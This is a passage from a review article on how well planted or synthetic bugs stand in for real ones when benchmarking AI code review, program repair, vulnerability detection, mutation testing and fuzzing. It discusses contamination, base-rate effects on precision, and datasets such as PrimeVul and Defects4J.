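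A possibly worse problem is that the 50 pull requests were bug fixes, and the paper describes no step that reversed them. If the models saw them as the developers had merged them, the bug was in the deleted lines, and a competent reviewer would have found little to criticize.

Kumar and colleagues also provide the best evidence against their own figure. They ran two of the models on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, an independent set of 50 real pull requests with 136 human-selected answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.364, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.271, compared with 0.050 on the first set of real pull requests. For Haiku, the gap between planted and real bugs shrinks from a factor of almost 13 to a factor of 2.3. Scores on the two sets of real pull requests differ by a factor of 5.5, so the choice of projects, answers and judge matters at least as much as whether someone planted the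 bugs.

Even the 2.3 figure does not isolate the effect of planting bugs, because the Martian pull requests also differ from the planted changes in size and programming language. A fairer test would plant bugs inside pull requests of normal length and have people write the answers for both the planted and the real bugs.

The planted bugs were also not all easy. They included two kinds of slow database query, one of which repeats a query for every item in a list. Four of the five models found none of the performance bugs in the benchmark, and the fifth found fewer than 5%. All five found about 70% of the security bugs.

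### Planted bugs that models solve less often

In repair, some planted bugs come out harder than real ones. Chen and colleagues used SWE-at-Scale, their bug generator trained on reversed fixes, to plant bugs in the files that SWE-bench Verified's fixes had changed. They did the same with older methods, including LLM-Modify, which simply asks a model to break a function, and LLM-Rewrite, in which a model tries to reimplement one. Four models then tried to repair the results:

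| Items | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 92% | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| LLM-Modify | 75–80% | 36–56% | 52–59% | 64–67% |
| LLM-Rewrite | 61–71% | 25–39% | 45–48% | 56–73% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33% | 17% | 35% | 37% |

The older methods have ranges because Chen and colleagues had three different models plant the bugs. Every model tested has a lower solve rate on each type of planted bug than on SWE-bench Verified, so scores on planted bugs don't always overstate ability.

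Contamination probably explains part of the difference, since models were trained on SWE-bench Verified's solutions. The results for LLM-Modify support this explanation. Yang and colleagues found that most LLM-Modify bugs were simple assignment mistakes, which are unlikely to be harder than the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. It seems more likely that scores on the real bugs are inflated or that the requests for the planted ones are poorly written.

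Chen and colleagues also list results for DeepSWE, 113 new tasks that people wrote for evaluation. Its creators did not merge their solutions into the original projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. The same four models solved between 24% and 63% of these tasks, far fewer than on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-at-Scale's items were harder than DeepSWE's for three of the models and easier for GPT-5.4-mini. But DeepSWE's tasks are deliberately long and cover five programming languages, so its low scores don't measure the effect of contamination alone.

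The issue descriptions may also make SWE-at-Scale look harder. Developers screened SWE-bench Verified's issues for clarity, whereas a model wrote SWE-at-Scale's. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that the bugs weren't trivial, but they don't report checking that each issue contained enough information to find the bug. If a third of the issues left out something essential, even a perfect programmer could solve only about two-thirds of the items, and the benchmark would look difficult because of missing information rather than hard bugs.

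Still, the bugs themselves probably differ in difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 75–80% of the LLM-Modify items but 48% of the SWE-at-Scale items, although both kinds of bug were in the same set of files. Contamination of SWE-bench Verified can't explain this gap, because both kinds of bug were planted. Differences in the requests could still be a cause, since a subtle bug may also be harder to describe. Patch length is a weaker explanation. SWE-at-Scale's bugs change 18.8 lines on average, against 14.3 for SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-at-Scale+ bugs change slightly fewer lines than SWE-at-Scale's and are harder for all four models.

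Szalontai and colleagues also found that artificial bugs differ greatly in difficulty. The 13 open-weight models they tested did consistently worse on MegaBugFix, whose bugs come from a model trained on human mistakes, than on existing bug-fixing benchmarks. Bugs in HumanEvalFix, a well-known older benchmark, involve only 1.1 changed lines on average.

### Security flaws that fail the same tests

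Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) came closer to a matched comparison for repair in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*. They gave each of 14 models one attempt to fix each of 15 real security flaws in Java projects and 41 planted variants of those flaws. A small language model had created the variants by altering the repaired code, and the researchers kept only the roughly 4% that failed the same tests as the original flaw, with the same error messages.

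All 14 models did better on the real flaws than on the variants. Mistral 8x7B did best, fixing 7 of the 15 real flaws (47%) and 7 of the 41 variants (17%). GPT-4 fixed 6 real flaws (40%) and 3 variants (7%).

One of the flaws shows why a planted variant might be harder. A function inserted a value into a web address without checking the result, so an attacker could reach restricted directories. The developers' fix added a check on the finished address. The planted variant keeps this check but applies it to the wrong piece of text, so it no longer stops the attack. The missing check in the original flaw is fairly easy to notice, but a model may wrongly treat the variant's check as effective. The variant changes only one word, as many of the hardware mutants do, so a small change doesn't always make a bug obvious.

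However, the numbers are less convincing than they look because the variants are unevenly distributed across flaws. Three flaws supplied 23 of the 41 variants. One of them had ten variants and another had seven, and no model fixed any of these 17. Failures on two difficult functions therefore count 17 times among the planted bugs and at most twice among the real ones. It would be fairer to average the results for each flaw's variants before comparing the 15 pairs.

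Contamination is again a possible cause. Most of the real flaws were listed in public vulnerability databases between 2013 and 2019, and their fixes are public too. For one flaw, all 14 models wrote exactly the same two lines as the official fix. They may have memorized the fix, but it was also a standard improvement to the encryption settings. The models are now old, and the study covers too few flaws to show what current models would do.

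### Bugs chosen to be hard, and bugs already caught

OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2024, when it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) evaluated CriticGPT on two sets of faulty ChatGPT answers. Paid programmers created the first set by inserting subtle bugs into the answers. The second set contained answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear error.

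The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe. This was partly by design. The programmers had access to a bug-finding model and were told to make sure it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this strictly but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The natural bugs were selected in the opposite way, because each was included only after somebody had spotted it. Neither set represents ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes, which would include natural bugs that the raters overlooked.

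Most collections of real bugs, including SWE-bench, are biased toward bugs that someone noticed. If unnoticed bugs are harder to find, these collections can overstate a reviewer's ability too.

Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained inserted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone therefore did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. A model developed on one kind of planted bug may look better on that kind than on the errors it is later used to find.

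### Which planted bugs overstate ability

The evidence that planted bugs overstate models' ability is strongest when a model judges short pieces of code by reading them and the bugs are small changes made by fixed rules. In Mahmud's comparison, such bugs cut the miss rate by about two-thirds but raised overall accuracy by less than three percentage points. Zhu and Ranawat's repair results suggest that rule-made bugs are also easier to fix, but differences between the designs could explain much of that gap. The twelvefold difference in Kumar and colleagues' study is not a sound estimate for code review in general.

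That conclusion doesn't extend to bugs that a trained model plants in large projects or that people design to escape detection. These can be harder than the real bugs in existing benchmarks. It is still unclear whether they are harder than real bugs that a model has never seen, because the best-known collection of real bugs is contaminated and the planted items come with unscreened requests.

The next step is to compare planted bugs with human ones on matched tasks, and much of the material for that already exists. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, started from 3,043 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. Two OpenAI models then each added one bug per program to separate copies of these programs and of 1,361 corrected ones. The resulting collection contains programs with human bugs, planted bugs or both, all for the same set of tasks and with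 the same tests. In a trial, the programs with both kinds of bug were the hardest to repair, as one would expect with two bugs to fix, but the trial was too small to settle how human and planted bugs compare on their own. Granger and colleagues also checked only that the altered programs had valid syntax, so anyone using the collection for this comparison would first have to confirm that each planted bug makes a test fail.

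## Does the share of faulty code in a benchmark match real code?

Many bug-detection benchmarks pair each faulty program with a correct version, so half of their code is faulty. The share of faulty code, called the base rate, is far smaller in ordinary software. A detector's precision falls as faults become rarer, so a benchmark with too many faults can make a nearly useless detector look excellent. Even review benchmarks built from real defects can have this problem.

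### One detector at two base rates

Suppose a detector finds 90% of faulty functions and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. In a set of 1,000 functions, half of them faulty, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 450/500, or 90%. If only 10 of the 1,000 functions are faulty, the detector finds 9 of them but also flags 99 of the 990 correct ones, so its precision is 9/108, or about 8%.

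In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate (the share of correct code that the detector flags), then

precision = *b* × *r* / [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

A model that flags 90% of faulty functions and 10% of correct ones has a precision (the share of flagged functions that are faulty) of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% when half the functions are faulty. When one function in a hundred is faulty, precision falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8.3%, and when one in 2,000 is faulty, it falls to about 0.4%. The models in Mahmud's hardware comparison rejected about a fifth of the correct modules, so a 10% false-alarm rate is not a pessimistic assumption.

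When the share of faulty functions drops from one in two to one in a hundred, recall stays at 90%, because it depends only on the faulty functions, while F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.15. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also stays at 90%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99% when one in a hundred is faulty.

### Detectors that failed on real repositories

Around 2020, researchers were training neural networks to find small mistakes in code, such as a wrong variable, a wrong operator or two swapped arguments. They had few real bugs, so they planted bugs in both the training and the test programs. The detectors were over 90% accurate on these tests, but when researchers ran them on real repositories, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct.

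*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) attributes the failure to distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used to build and test a model and the data it is later used on. The paper identifies two such mismatches: real bugs differ from planted ones, and correct programs greatly outnumber faulty ones, by about 2,000 to one according to an earlier study it cites.

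To separate the two effects, they tested a detector of wrong-variable bugs in Python on three sets of functions:

1. The first set had 336 correct functions and 336 with planted bugs. The detector was close to perfect.
2. The second set had 336 real bugs from GitHub in place of the planted ones. Precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%.
3. The third set had the same real bugs but 61,539 correct functions, or about 183 for each bug. Precision was only 3%.

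The switch to real bugs therefore mainly made the detector miss more bugs, while the lower share of faulty code made nearly all its alarms false. Results from He and colleagues' main experiment fit this explanation. A detector trained only on planted bugs found 35.4% of the real wrong-variable bugs, with a precision of 3.4%. These figures imply that it found about 119 bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The same detector would have a precision of about 87% on a set with equal numbers of faulty and correct functions.

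### Training in two phases

He and colleagues tried to fix both mismatches by training a model in two phases. It learned first from about 150,000 correct functions and a copy of each with a planted bug, then from a few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of correct functions. They also gave less weight to examples that the model already classified confidently, so that the many easy, correct functions would not dominate training.

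For comparison, they trained a version whose second phase had the same large share of correct code but still used planted bugs. The table gives precision, then recall, on real bugs:

| Second phase | Wrong variable | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3%, 35% | 10%, 49% | 1%, 40% |
| Planted bugs, mostly correct code | 36%, 6% | 27%, 6% | 44%, 8% |
| Real bugs, mostly correct code | 65%, 14% | 52%, 44% | 74%, 6% |

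Changing only the proportions made the detectors flag code much less readily. Their precision rose, but they missed over 90% of the bugs. Also using real bugs improved both precision and recall for wrong variables and wrong operators. For swapped arguments, it raised precision but slightly lowered recall. When He and colleagues varied the detectors' threshold for flagging code, the full method had no clear advantage for swapped arguments, so the higher precision may come mostly from flagging code less readily.

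The planted bugs were still useful. Without the first phase, the models for wrong variables and swapped arguments found nothing at all.

He and colleagues then ran the fully trained detectors on other repositories and inspected 100 warnings of each type. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Of the swapped-argument warnings, 17 were bugs and 80 were false alarms, so precision was far below the 74% in the table. Even results from a test set with real bugs and mostly correct code did not reliably predict that detector's performance on other repositories.

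### The Juliet test suite

Security researchers also lacked real examples of vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. Many used the Juliet test suite, which the US National Security Agency created to evaluate bug-finding tools. *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* (Arasteh and Hauser, 2025) describes Juliet as a set of small artificial programs in C, C++ and Java, each with a vulnerable and a harmless version. It covers more than a hundred types of flaw. *ROMEO* (2021) points out that Juliet's labels are almost always right because its creators planted the flaws. However, Juliet contains many more duplicates than collections of real code do.

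Detectors developed on such programs did badly on real ones. VulDeePecker, an early neural detector, was built on both Juliet programs and real vulnerabilities. Its precision fell from a reported 87% to 11% on real code, according to *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a review. Retraining it on real code raised its precision only to 18%. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) reports that the F1 of several detectors fell by about 73% on average, and by 54% even with retraining.

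The small gain from retraining suggests that artificial training examples were only part of the problem. Real code may also be harder to judge, and its labels are less reliable. Conventional analysis tools, which don't learn from examples, also did much worse on real code than on synthetic code in *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph* (2020).

Arasteh and Hauser tested more directly whether training on Juliet carries over to real code. They trained two flaw detectors for compiled programs on Juliet and tried them on 24 real vulnerabilities from packages for Debian, a version of Linux. Bin2vec, which examines whole functions, found 2. BinHunter, which first extracts the parts of a function most relevant to a possible flaw, found 17. Arasteh and Hauser think this extraction helped because Juliet's functions are much smaller than real ones. If so, Bin2vec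 failed largely because of the code around the flaws. But the sample is small, and these counts don't include false alarms.

### From BigVul to PrimeVul

A benchmark built from real vulnerabilities can still contain wrong labels and duplicated code. BigVul, a popular collection, has functions from 348 open-source C and C++ projects. Its creators looked for commits (saved sets of changes) that fixed a vulnerability, and labelled the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. But developers often change other functions in the same commit. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, cite a manual check in which only 25% of the sampled "vulnerable" functions in BigVul were labelled correctly. They also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set were exact copies of functions in its training set.

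Ding and colleagues built a replacement called PrimeVul by merging BigVul with three similar collections, removing duplicates and applying stricter labelling rules. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed in a security fix, or if the vulnerability's official description pointed to it. In samples checked by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were right. They also put the newest code in the test set, so models couldn't learn from later fixes. About 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable.

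StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, did far worse on the new benchmark:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Vulnerable functions flagged in the paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 77% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 2% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 10% |

Wrong labels and duplicates are the likelier causes of this drop. Planted bugs can't explain it, because BigVul also consists of real code. A lower base rate can't fully explain it either. It reduces F1, but it doesn't change the share of vulnerable functions that a given model flags, which fell from 77% to 2%. The often-quoted F1 of 3.09% partly reflects training on BigVul's poor labels, but StarCoder2's F1 was still only 18.05% after training on PrimeVul.

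### Two stricter ways of scoring

Ding and colleagues proposed a Vulnerability Detection Score to replace accuracy and F1. The score is the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when it is adjusted to flag at most 0.5% of harmless functions. If one function in a hundred were vulnerable, a detector that flagged 0.5% of harmless functions and found 90% of vulnerable ones would be right about 65% of the time when it flagged a function. CodeBERT had an F1 of 62.88% on BigVul but missed 82% of the vulnerabilities there under the 0.5% limit. StarCoder2, a larger model, missed about 90% on PrimeVul, even after training on that dataset.

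Ding and colleagues also introduced a paired test. A model judges a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, and gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. A model that flagged every function would have an F1 of 67% on these pairs but would get no credit on the paired test.

GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.94% of the pairs right and random guessing got 22.70%, but comparing these scores is misleading because they depend on how often a model flags code. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) explains that a model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, which is 25% if *p* is 0.5 but only 9% if *p* is 0.9. Such a model also reverses the same share of pairs, clearing the vulnerable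 version and flagging the repaired one, so subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes the effect of guessing. GPT-4 reversed 8.33% of the pairs, so it did slightly better than chance, by 4.6 percentage points.

### Recent models on PrimeVul

Recent models get respectable scores when each function is scored separately. In *TREAT* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 reached an F1 of 73.7% on single PrimeVul functions. *Reva* (2026) trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model and reports about 66% accuracy on functions from the paired training data, where guessing would give 50%.

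The paired test is still hard for a model that sees one function and gives one verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs, and they got between 7% and 18% right. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9% and GPT-5.2 scored 8%. Results for four of the models on a larger set of 1,000 pairs, partly from PrimeVul, show why F1 can be misleading:

| Model | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | Both versions flagged | F1 |
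|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 2% | 53% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 2% | 82% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 4% | 53% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 11% | 44% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models but got fewer pairs right than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, because it flagged nearly everything. Across the seven models and six benchmarks, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions in a pair (rank correlation 0.86) but barely with how many pairs it got right (0.16).

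These low scores may understate what the models can do. Whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere, such as an earlier check of the function's input. Cichoń and Dmitruk also used only one prompt, and nobody has measured how well people do on the same pairs.

More elaborate systems do better. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model analyse each function in different ways and debate their disagreements. The system got 40% of PrimeVul's pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite another system that first works out how the code is supposed to behave and reaches 64%. But the paired test still contains both versions of a function in equal numbers, so even separating the easy pairs perfectly wouldn't show how many false alarms a system raises in a whole project.

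### Scanning whole projects

Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, built a test set from complete versions of ten large projects, including Linux and the Chromium browser. It has 1,110 functions with known vulnerabilities and 913,249 others, so about one function in 820 is known to be vulnerable. LineVul, a detector trained on BigVul, had 96% precision on BigVul and 1% on the new set.

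LineVul's results almost match those of the invented detector in the worked example. It found 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. With equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions, those rates would give a precision of 89%, so most of the drop in precision comes from the base rate. LineVul's recall may be inflated, because the vulnerable functions in the new test also came from BigVul. Some of the functions counted as false alarms may contain vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet.

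Training on realistic proportions from the start didn't help. LineVul then cleared practically everything, which gave it 99% accuracy and a recall of zero.

Coding agents, by contrast, can search a project and report only the problems they consider likely. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) on projects containing 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities. Together the agents made 131 of 220 possible correct detections (60%), and their precision was 32%. Both agents did much better on memory leaks when they were told which functions in each project reserve and release memory. Claude Code's recall on those leaks rose from 80% to 96%.

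Li and colleagues also ran these agents, five specialised AI detectors and four conventional tools on 24 projects and modules in active development. Of 6,442 sampled warnings, 5,896 (92%) were false. The share varied widely between tools, and for the best tool it was only 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. Codex classified most of the warnings, including its own, although people checked samples of its work. The scan could not measure how many vulnerabilities each tool missed, because nobody knows how many these projects contain.

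## When can an artificial fault stand in for a real one?

Researchers in software testing have used planted bugs since the 1970s. They can judge a planted bug by whether it makes the same tests fail as a real one, rather than by how realistic it looks. By this standard, sets of simple mutants (programs with a small planted change) are often good substitutes for real bugs, even though few mutants look like real bugs. However, researchers developed this standard for grading tests, whereas coding benchmarks use planted bugs to grade models.

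### How mutation testing works

If all of a project's tests pass, the code may be correct, or the tests may check very little. Mutation testing helps to show which. A tool makes many mutants of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on each mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. A mutant that passes every test usually indicates a gap in the tests, although some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing `window < 1` to `window <= 0` in the `moving_average` function makes no difference if the window is a whole number.

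DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed mutation testing in 1978, based on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write code that is correct or nearly correct, so most real bugs are small departures from correct code. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors will also catch more complex ones. If the coupling effect holds, mutants can be useful for grading tests even if they look nothing like real bugs.

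Suppose a project has two tests of `moving_average`, and a developer adds a third after a customer reports that the last average is missing. The table shows the test results for this real bug and for two mutants of the correct function. Mutant A changes `+ 1` to `- 1` in the loop, and Mutant B changes `window < 1` to `window < 0`.

| Test | Correct result | Real bug | Mutant A | Mutant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
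| Old: values 2, 4 with window 3 | Empty list | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Old: values 2, 4 with window 0 | `ValueError` | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| New: values 2, 4, 6, 8 with window 2 | 3, 5, 7 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Mutant A is coupled to the real bug, because the test that catches the bug also catches the mutant. The two don't behave identically, since on the new test the real bug returns 3 and 5 while Mutant A returns only 3. But Mutant A passes both old tests, so if the developer had run mutation testing earlier, a new test written to catch it would probably have exposed the real bug too. Mutant B is not coupled to the bug. The old tests already caught it, so it would not have prompted the developer to write a new one.

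### How often real bugs are coupled to mutants

Early evidence for coupling was limited. Andrews and colleagues (2005) found that tests caught mutants about as often as real bugs, and that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to catch than real ones. But only one of their eight programs contained real bugs, and other researchers re-examining it with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation.

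Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger study in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs and found 357 real bugs that a test could reproduce and whose fixes they could separate from unrelated changes. For each bug, they assembled pairs of developer-written test suites that differed only by one test, which exposed the bug. They then made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected code and checked whether the extra test caught any mutants that the other tests missed. It did for 262 of the 357 bugs (73%).

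Test coverage partly explains this result, because a test that runs previously untested code will probably catch some mutants there, whatever the bug is. Extra tests that reached no new lines still caught additional mutants in 59% of cases, but only two on average, compared with 28 for tests that did reach new lines. Just and colleagues made more than 600 mutants per bug, so a real bug is typically coupled to a tiny share of the mutants of the same code. A large set of mutants can therefore be a good substitute for real bugs even if most individual mutants are not. This matters for benchmarks because each item usually contains only one planted bug.

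Just and colleagues also used test-writing tools to generate about 35,000 test suites. For 194 of the bugs, some of these suites caught the bug and others missed it. In 182 of these cases, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. Later studies, including one at Google, also found strong coupling, according to Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*.

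For the other 95 bugs, the test that exposed the bug caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues thought better rules would help with 32 of these. For instance, existing rules seldom remove a `return` statement, swap two arguments of the same type, or replace a library function with a similar one. A model made this last mistake with base64 encoding in pydantic.

They saw no obvious rule to cover the remaining 63. In 37, the algorithm was wrong, and the developers had to change or rewrite it. Seven came from extra code that the fix removed, and five from calling the wrong one of two related methods. A few others involved numerical problems such as overflow, where a result is too large to store. The five programs were well tested, and an automated test could trigger every bug, so coupling may be weaker for other software and other bugs.

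### Rebuilding real bugs from mutations

Mutants usually don't look like real bugs, though they can still be coupled to them. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, tried to turn corrected code back into the faulty code by applying a series of mutation rules. They used 397 bugs from five programs in Defects4J, a collection that grew out of Just and colleagues' work. Just and colleagues had also studied four of these programs. The fixes involved 471 file changes. For each change, a search program looked for a short chain of mutations that would turn the corrected file's syntax tree into the faulty file's.

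With the 11 default rules of PIT, a widely used mutation tool, the search rebuilt 14 of the 471 files (3%), each with a single mutation. Stein and colleagues then added five more flexible rules, including one that can replace any name with another valid name. This raised the total to 27 (6%).

The main obstacle was that faulty code often contains something that the corrected code lacks, such as a different method call. A rule can easily delete a call, but adding one would require choosing from an enormous number of possible calls and places to put them, almost all of them wrong. Missing or unnecessary `if` blocks caused similar problems.

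Stein and colleagues conclude that common mutation rules don't represent real bugs, but they think the competent programmer hypothesis is probably true. Their search partly rebuilt many of the files, and they doubled the length of these unfinished mutation chains to estimate that 60% of the bugs would need ten mutations or fewer. This is a rough extrapolation, and people can disagree about whether code that needs ten changes is "nearly correct". Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) counted the tokens changed by bug fixes in more than 4,000 projects and found that most real bugs differed from the correct code by more than a typical mutant does. Stein and colleagues object that many of those fixes were probably mislabelled improvements or included unrelated changes.

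Just and colleagues' 73% and Stein and colleagues' 3% don't conflict, even though they come from largely the same programs. A test that checks the last value in a list can catch any bug that corrupts that value, whether the cause is one wrong symbol or a badly designed algorithm.

### Bugs that look alike and bugs that behave alike

Several groups have tried to make planted bugs more realistic by training models on real ones, as Chen and colleagues did for SWE-at-Scale. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) checked whether planted bugs that look more like real ones also behave more like them. They found that similar text did not predict similar behaviour.

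They measured similarity of behaviour with the Ochiai coefficient. If *a* tests fail on the real bug, *b* tests fail on the planted one and *s* tests fail on both, then

similarity = *s* / √(*a* × *b*)

Suppose the developer of `moving_average` adds a fourth test, which checks only the first average of 2, 4, 6 with window 2. The real bug passes because it still returns 3, but Mutant A fails because it returns an empty list. The real bug fails one test, and Mutant A fails that test and the new one, so their similarity is 1/√(1 × 2), or about 0.71. A similarity of 1 means that both fail exactly the same tests.

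Ojdanic and colleagues planted bugs in the Defects4J programs with four tools and counted the real bugs for which a tool produced at least one planted bug with a similarity of 1:

| Tool | How it plants bugs | Real bugs matched |
|---|---|---|
| IBIR | Reverses common patterns of bug fixes | 76% |
| PIT | Applies simple fixed rules | 65% |
| µBERT | Uses a language model trained on code | 61% |
| DeepMutation | Imitates about 787,000 real bug fixes in reverse | 10% |

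DeepMutation, which learned directly from real fixes, did worst, partly because it made far fewer bugs than the other tools and so had fewer chances of a match. Its bugs were also easier to catch. When Ojdanic and colleagues compared equal numbers of bugs, µBERT did about as well as PIT, and IBIR still led by about 10%. *IBIR* (2020) reports that many of the tool's planted bugs had little similarity to the real bug it was trying to imitate, so even IBIR needs many attempts.

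A similarity of 1 is also less demanding than it sounds. Just and colleagues found that developers usually wrote only one test to expose a bug. If a real bug fails only that test, any mutant that fails the same test and no other has a similarity of 1.

An artificial fault that behaves like a real one may be enough for grading tests but not for grading a model that reads code, as one of Ojdanic and colleagues' examples shows. A Java method looks up an object and checks that it exists before using it. In the real bug, the check is missing. A standard mutant keeps the check but replaces its condition with `true`, so the program always uses the object. The two versions behave identically, so no test can distinguish them. But a reader would probably notice a condition that is always true, and the real bug contains no such clue.

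### Do planted bugs rank bug-finding tools correctly?

Security researchers use planted bugs to compare fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. Many of these bugs come from LAVA, a system that in its basic form makes a program crash when certain bytes of its input equal a particular number. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the targets also contained a total of 50 known real bugs, but no fuzzer found any of them, so the experiment could not show whether fuzzers rank the same on planted bugs as on real ones.

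The fuzzers' failure to find any real bugs probably exaggerates how hard those bugs were to find. Most of them corrupt memory without reliably causing a crash, and the researchers hadn't switched on the detector that reveals such errors. In tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, the 17 real bugs they examined appear only with command-line options they didn't use. Improved versions of two of the fuzzers later found three of the four real bugs in another target program, `file`.

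Still, the planted bugs were unusually easy to reach, because LAVA puts them along a path that a known input already takes through the program. In the three targets with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs (84%) were at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. By contrast, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that code to reach two of the real bugs in `file`. This comparison has its own bias, because years of fuzzing had probably already removed the easier bugs from `file`.

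Some of the planted bugs were also easy for fuzzers to find once they had the right constants. AFL, a popular fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own. It found 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of constants from the program, which often included the numbers that trigger the bugs. Real bugs rarely depend on one such number. A ranking of fuzzers based on these planted bugs could therefore reflect how well each one guesses constants, which may matter much less for real bugs.

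### Faults in deep-learning programs

Mutation testing is harder for programs that train neural networks, because training the same network twice can give different results. Ahmed and colleagues studied 86 real faults from such programs, including unsuitable activation functions (the formulas that determine a neuron's output) and errors in training data. They made mutants of the corrected versions with two tools. DeepCrime changed the training program or data before training, and the other tool changed the network after training.

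They trained each version five times and recorded how often each test input exposed the mutant and how often it exposed the real fault. If these two frequencies are *m* and *f*, their two measures of realism, with sums over all test inputs, are

coupling strength = Σ min(*m*, *f*) / Σ *m*

overlap = Σ min(*m*, *f*) / Σ max(*m*, *f*)

Suppose 40 inputs always expose a mutant, 100 always expose the real fault, and 24 always expose both. The coupling strength is the share of the mutant-exposing inputs that also expose the fault, which is 24/40, or 0.6. The overlap is lower, at 24/116, or about 0.21, because its denominator also includes the other 76 inputs that expose the fault.

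The real results followed this pattern. For most of the rules that DeepCrime applied before training, median coupling strength was above 0.5, but median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Mutants made after training generally did worse on both measures, though they take far less compute because the network doesn't have to be retrained. So even the better mutants reproduced only a small part of the real faults' behaviour.

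Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, compared 305 faults from five benchmarks by hand with DeepCrime's 24 rules. They judged that these rules, applied repeatedly if necessary, could reproduce 62 of the faults (20%). Excluding two benchmarks that consist almost entirely of faults DeepCrime doesn't cover raises the share to 43%.

Jahangirova and colleagues also found that many of the "real" faults were not faithful copies. Only 47 of the 305 (15%) met all four conditions: the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and the training data were realistic. In one case, a programmer had asked online why a network never predicted negative numbers, and listed some expected values as an illustration. The benchmark's builders rearranged those values into columns and used them as the entire training set.

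These problems may also affect Ahmed and colleagues' results, because 67 of their 86 faults came from three of the same benchmarks. Some of their mutants' scores, whether low or high, may come from comparisons with faults that other researchers had partly invented.

### Grading tests and grading models

An artificial fault can be a valid substitute for one purpose and not for another. Coupling supports using mutants to grade a test suite, because suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real bugs. It doesn't show that a model will find mutants as hard to spot or repair as real bugs. A test only has to run the code and check the result, while a model has to notice the fault by reading or work out how to fix it. Just and colleagues considered it unclear whether repair tools that do well on mutants would do equally well on real bugs.

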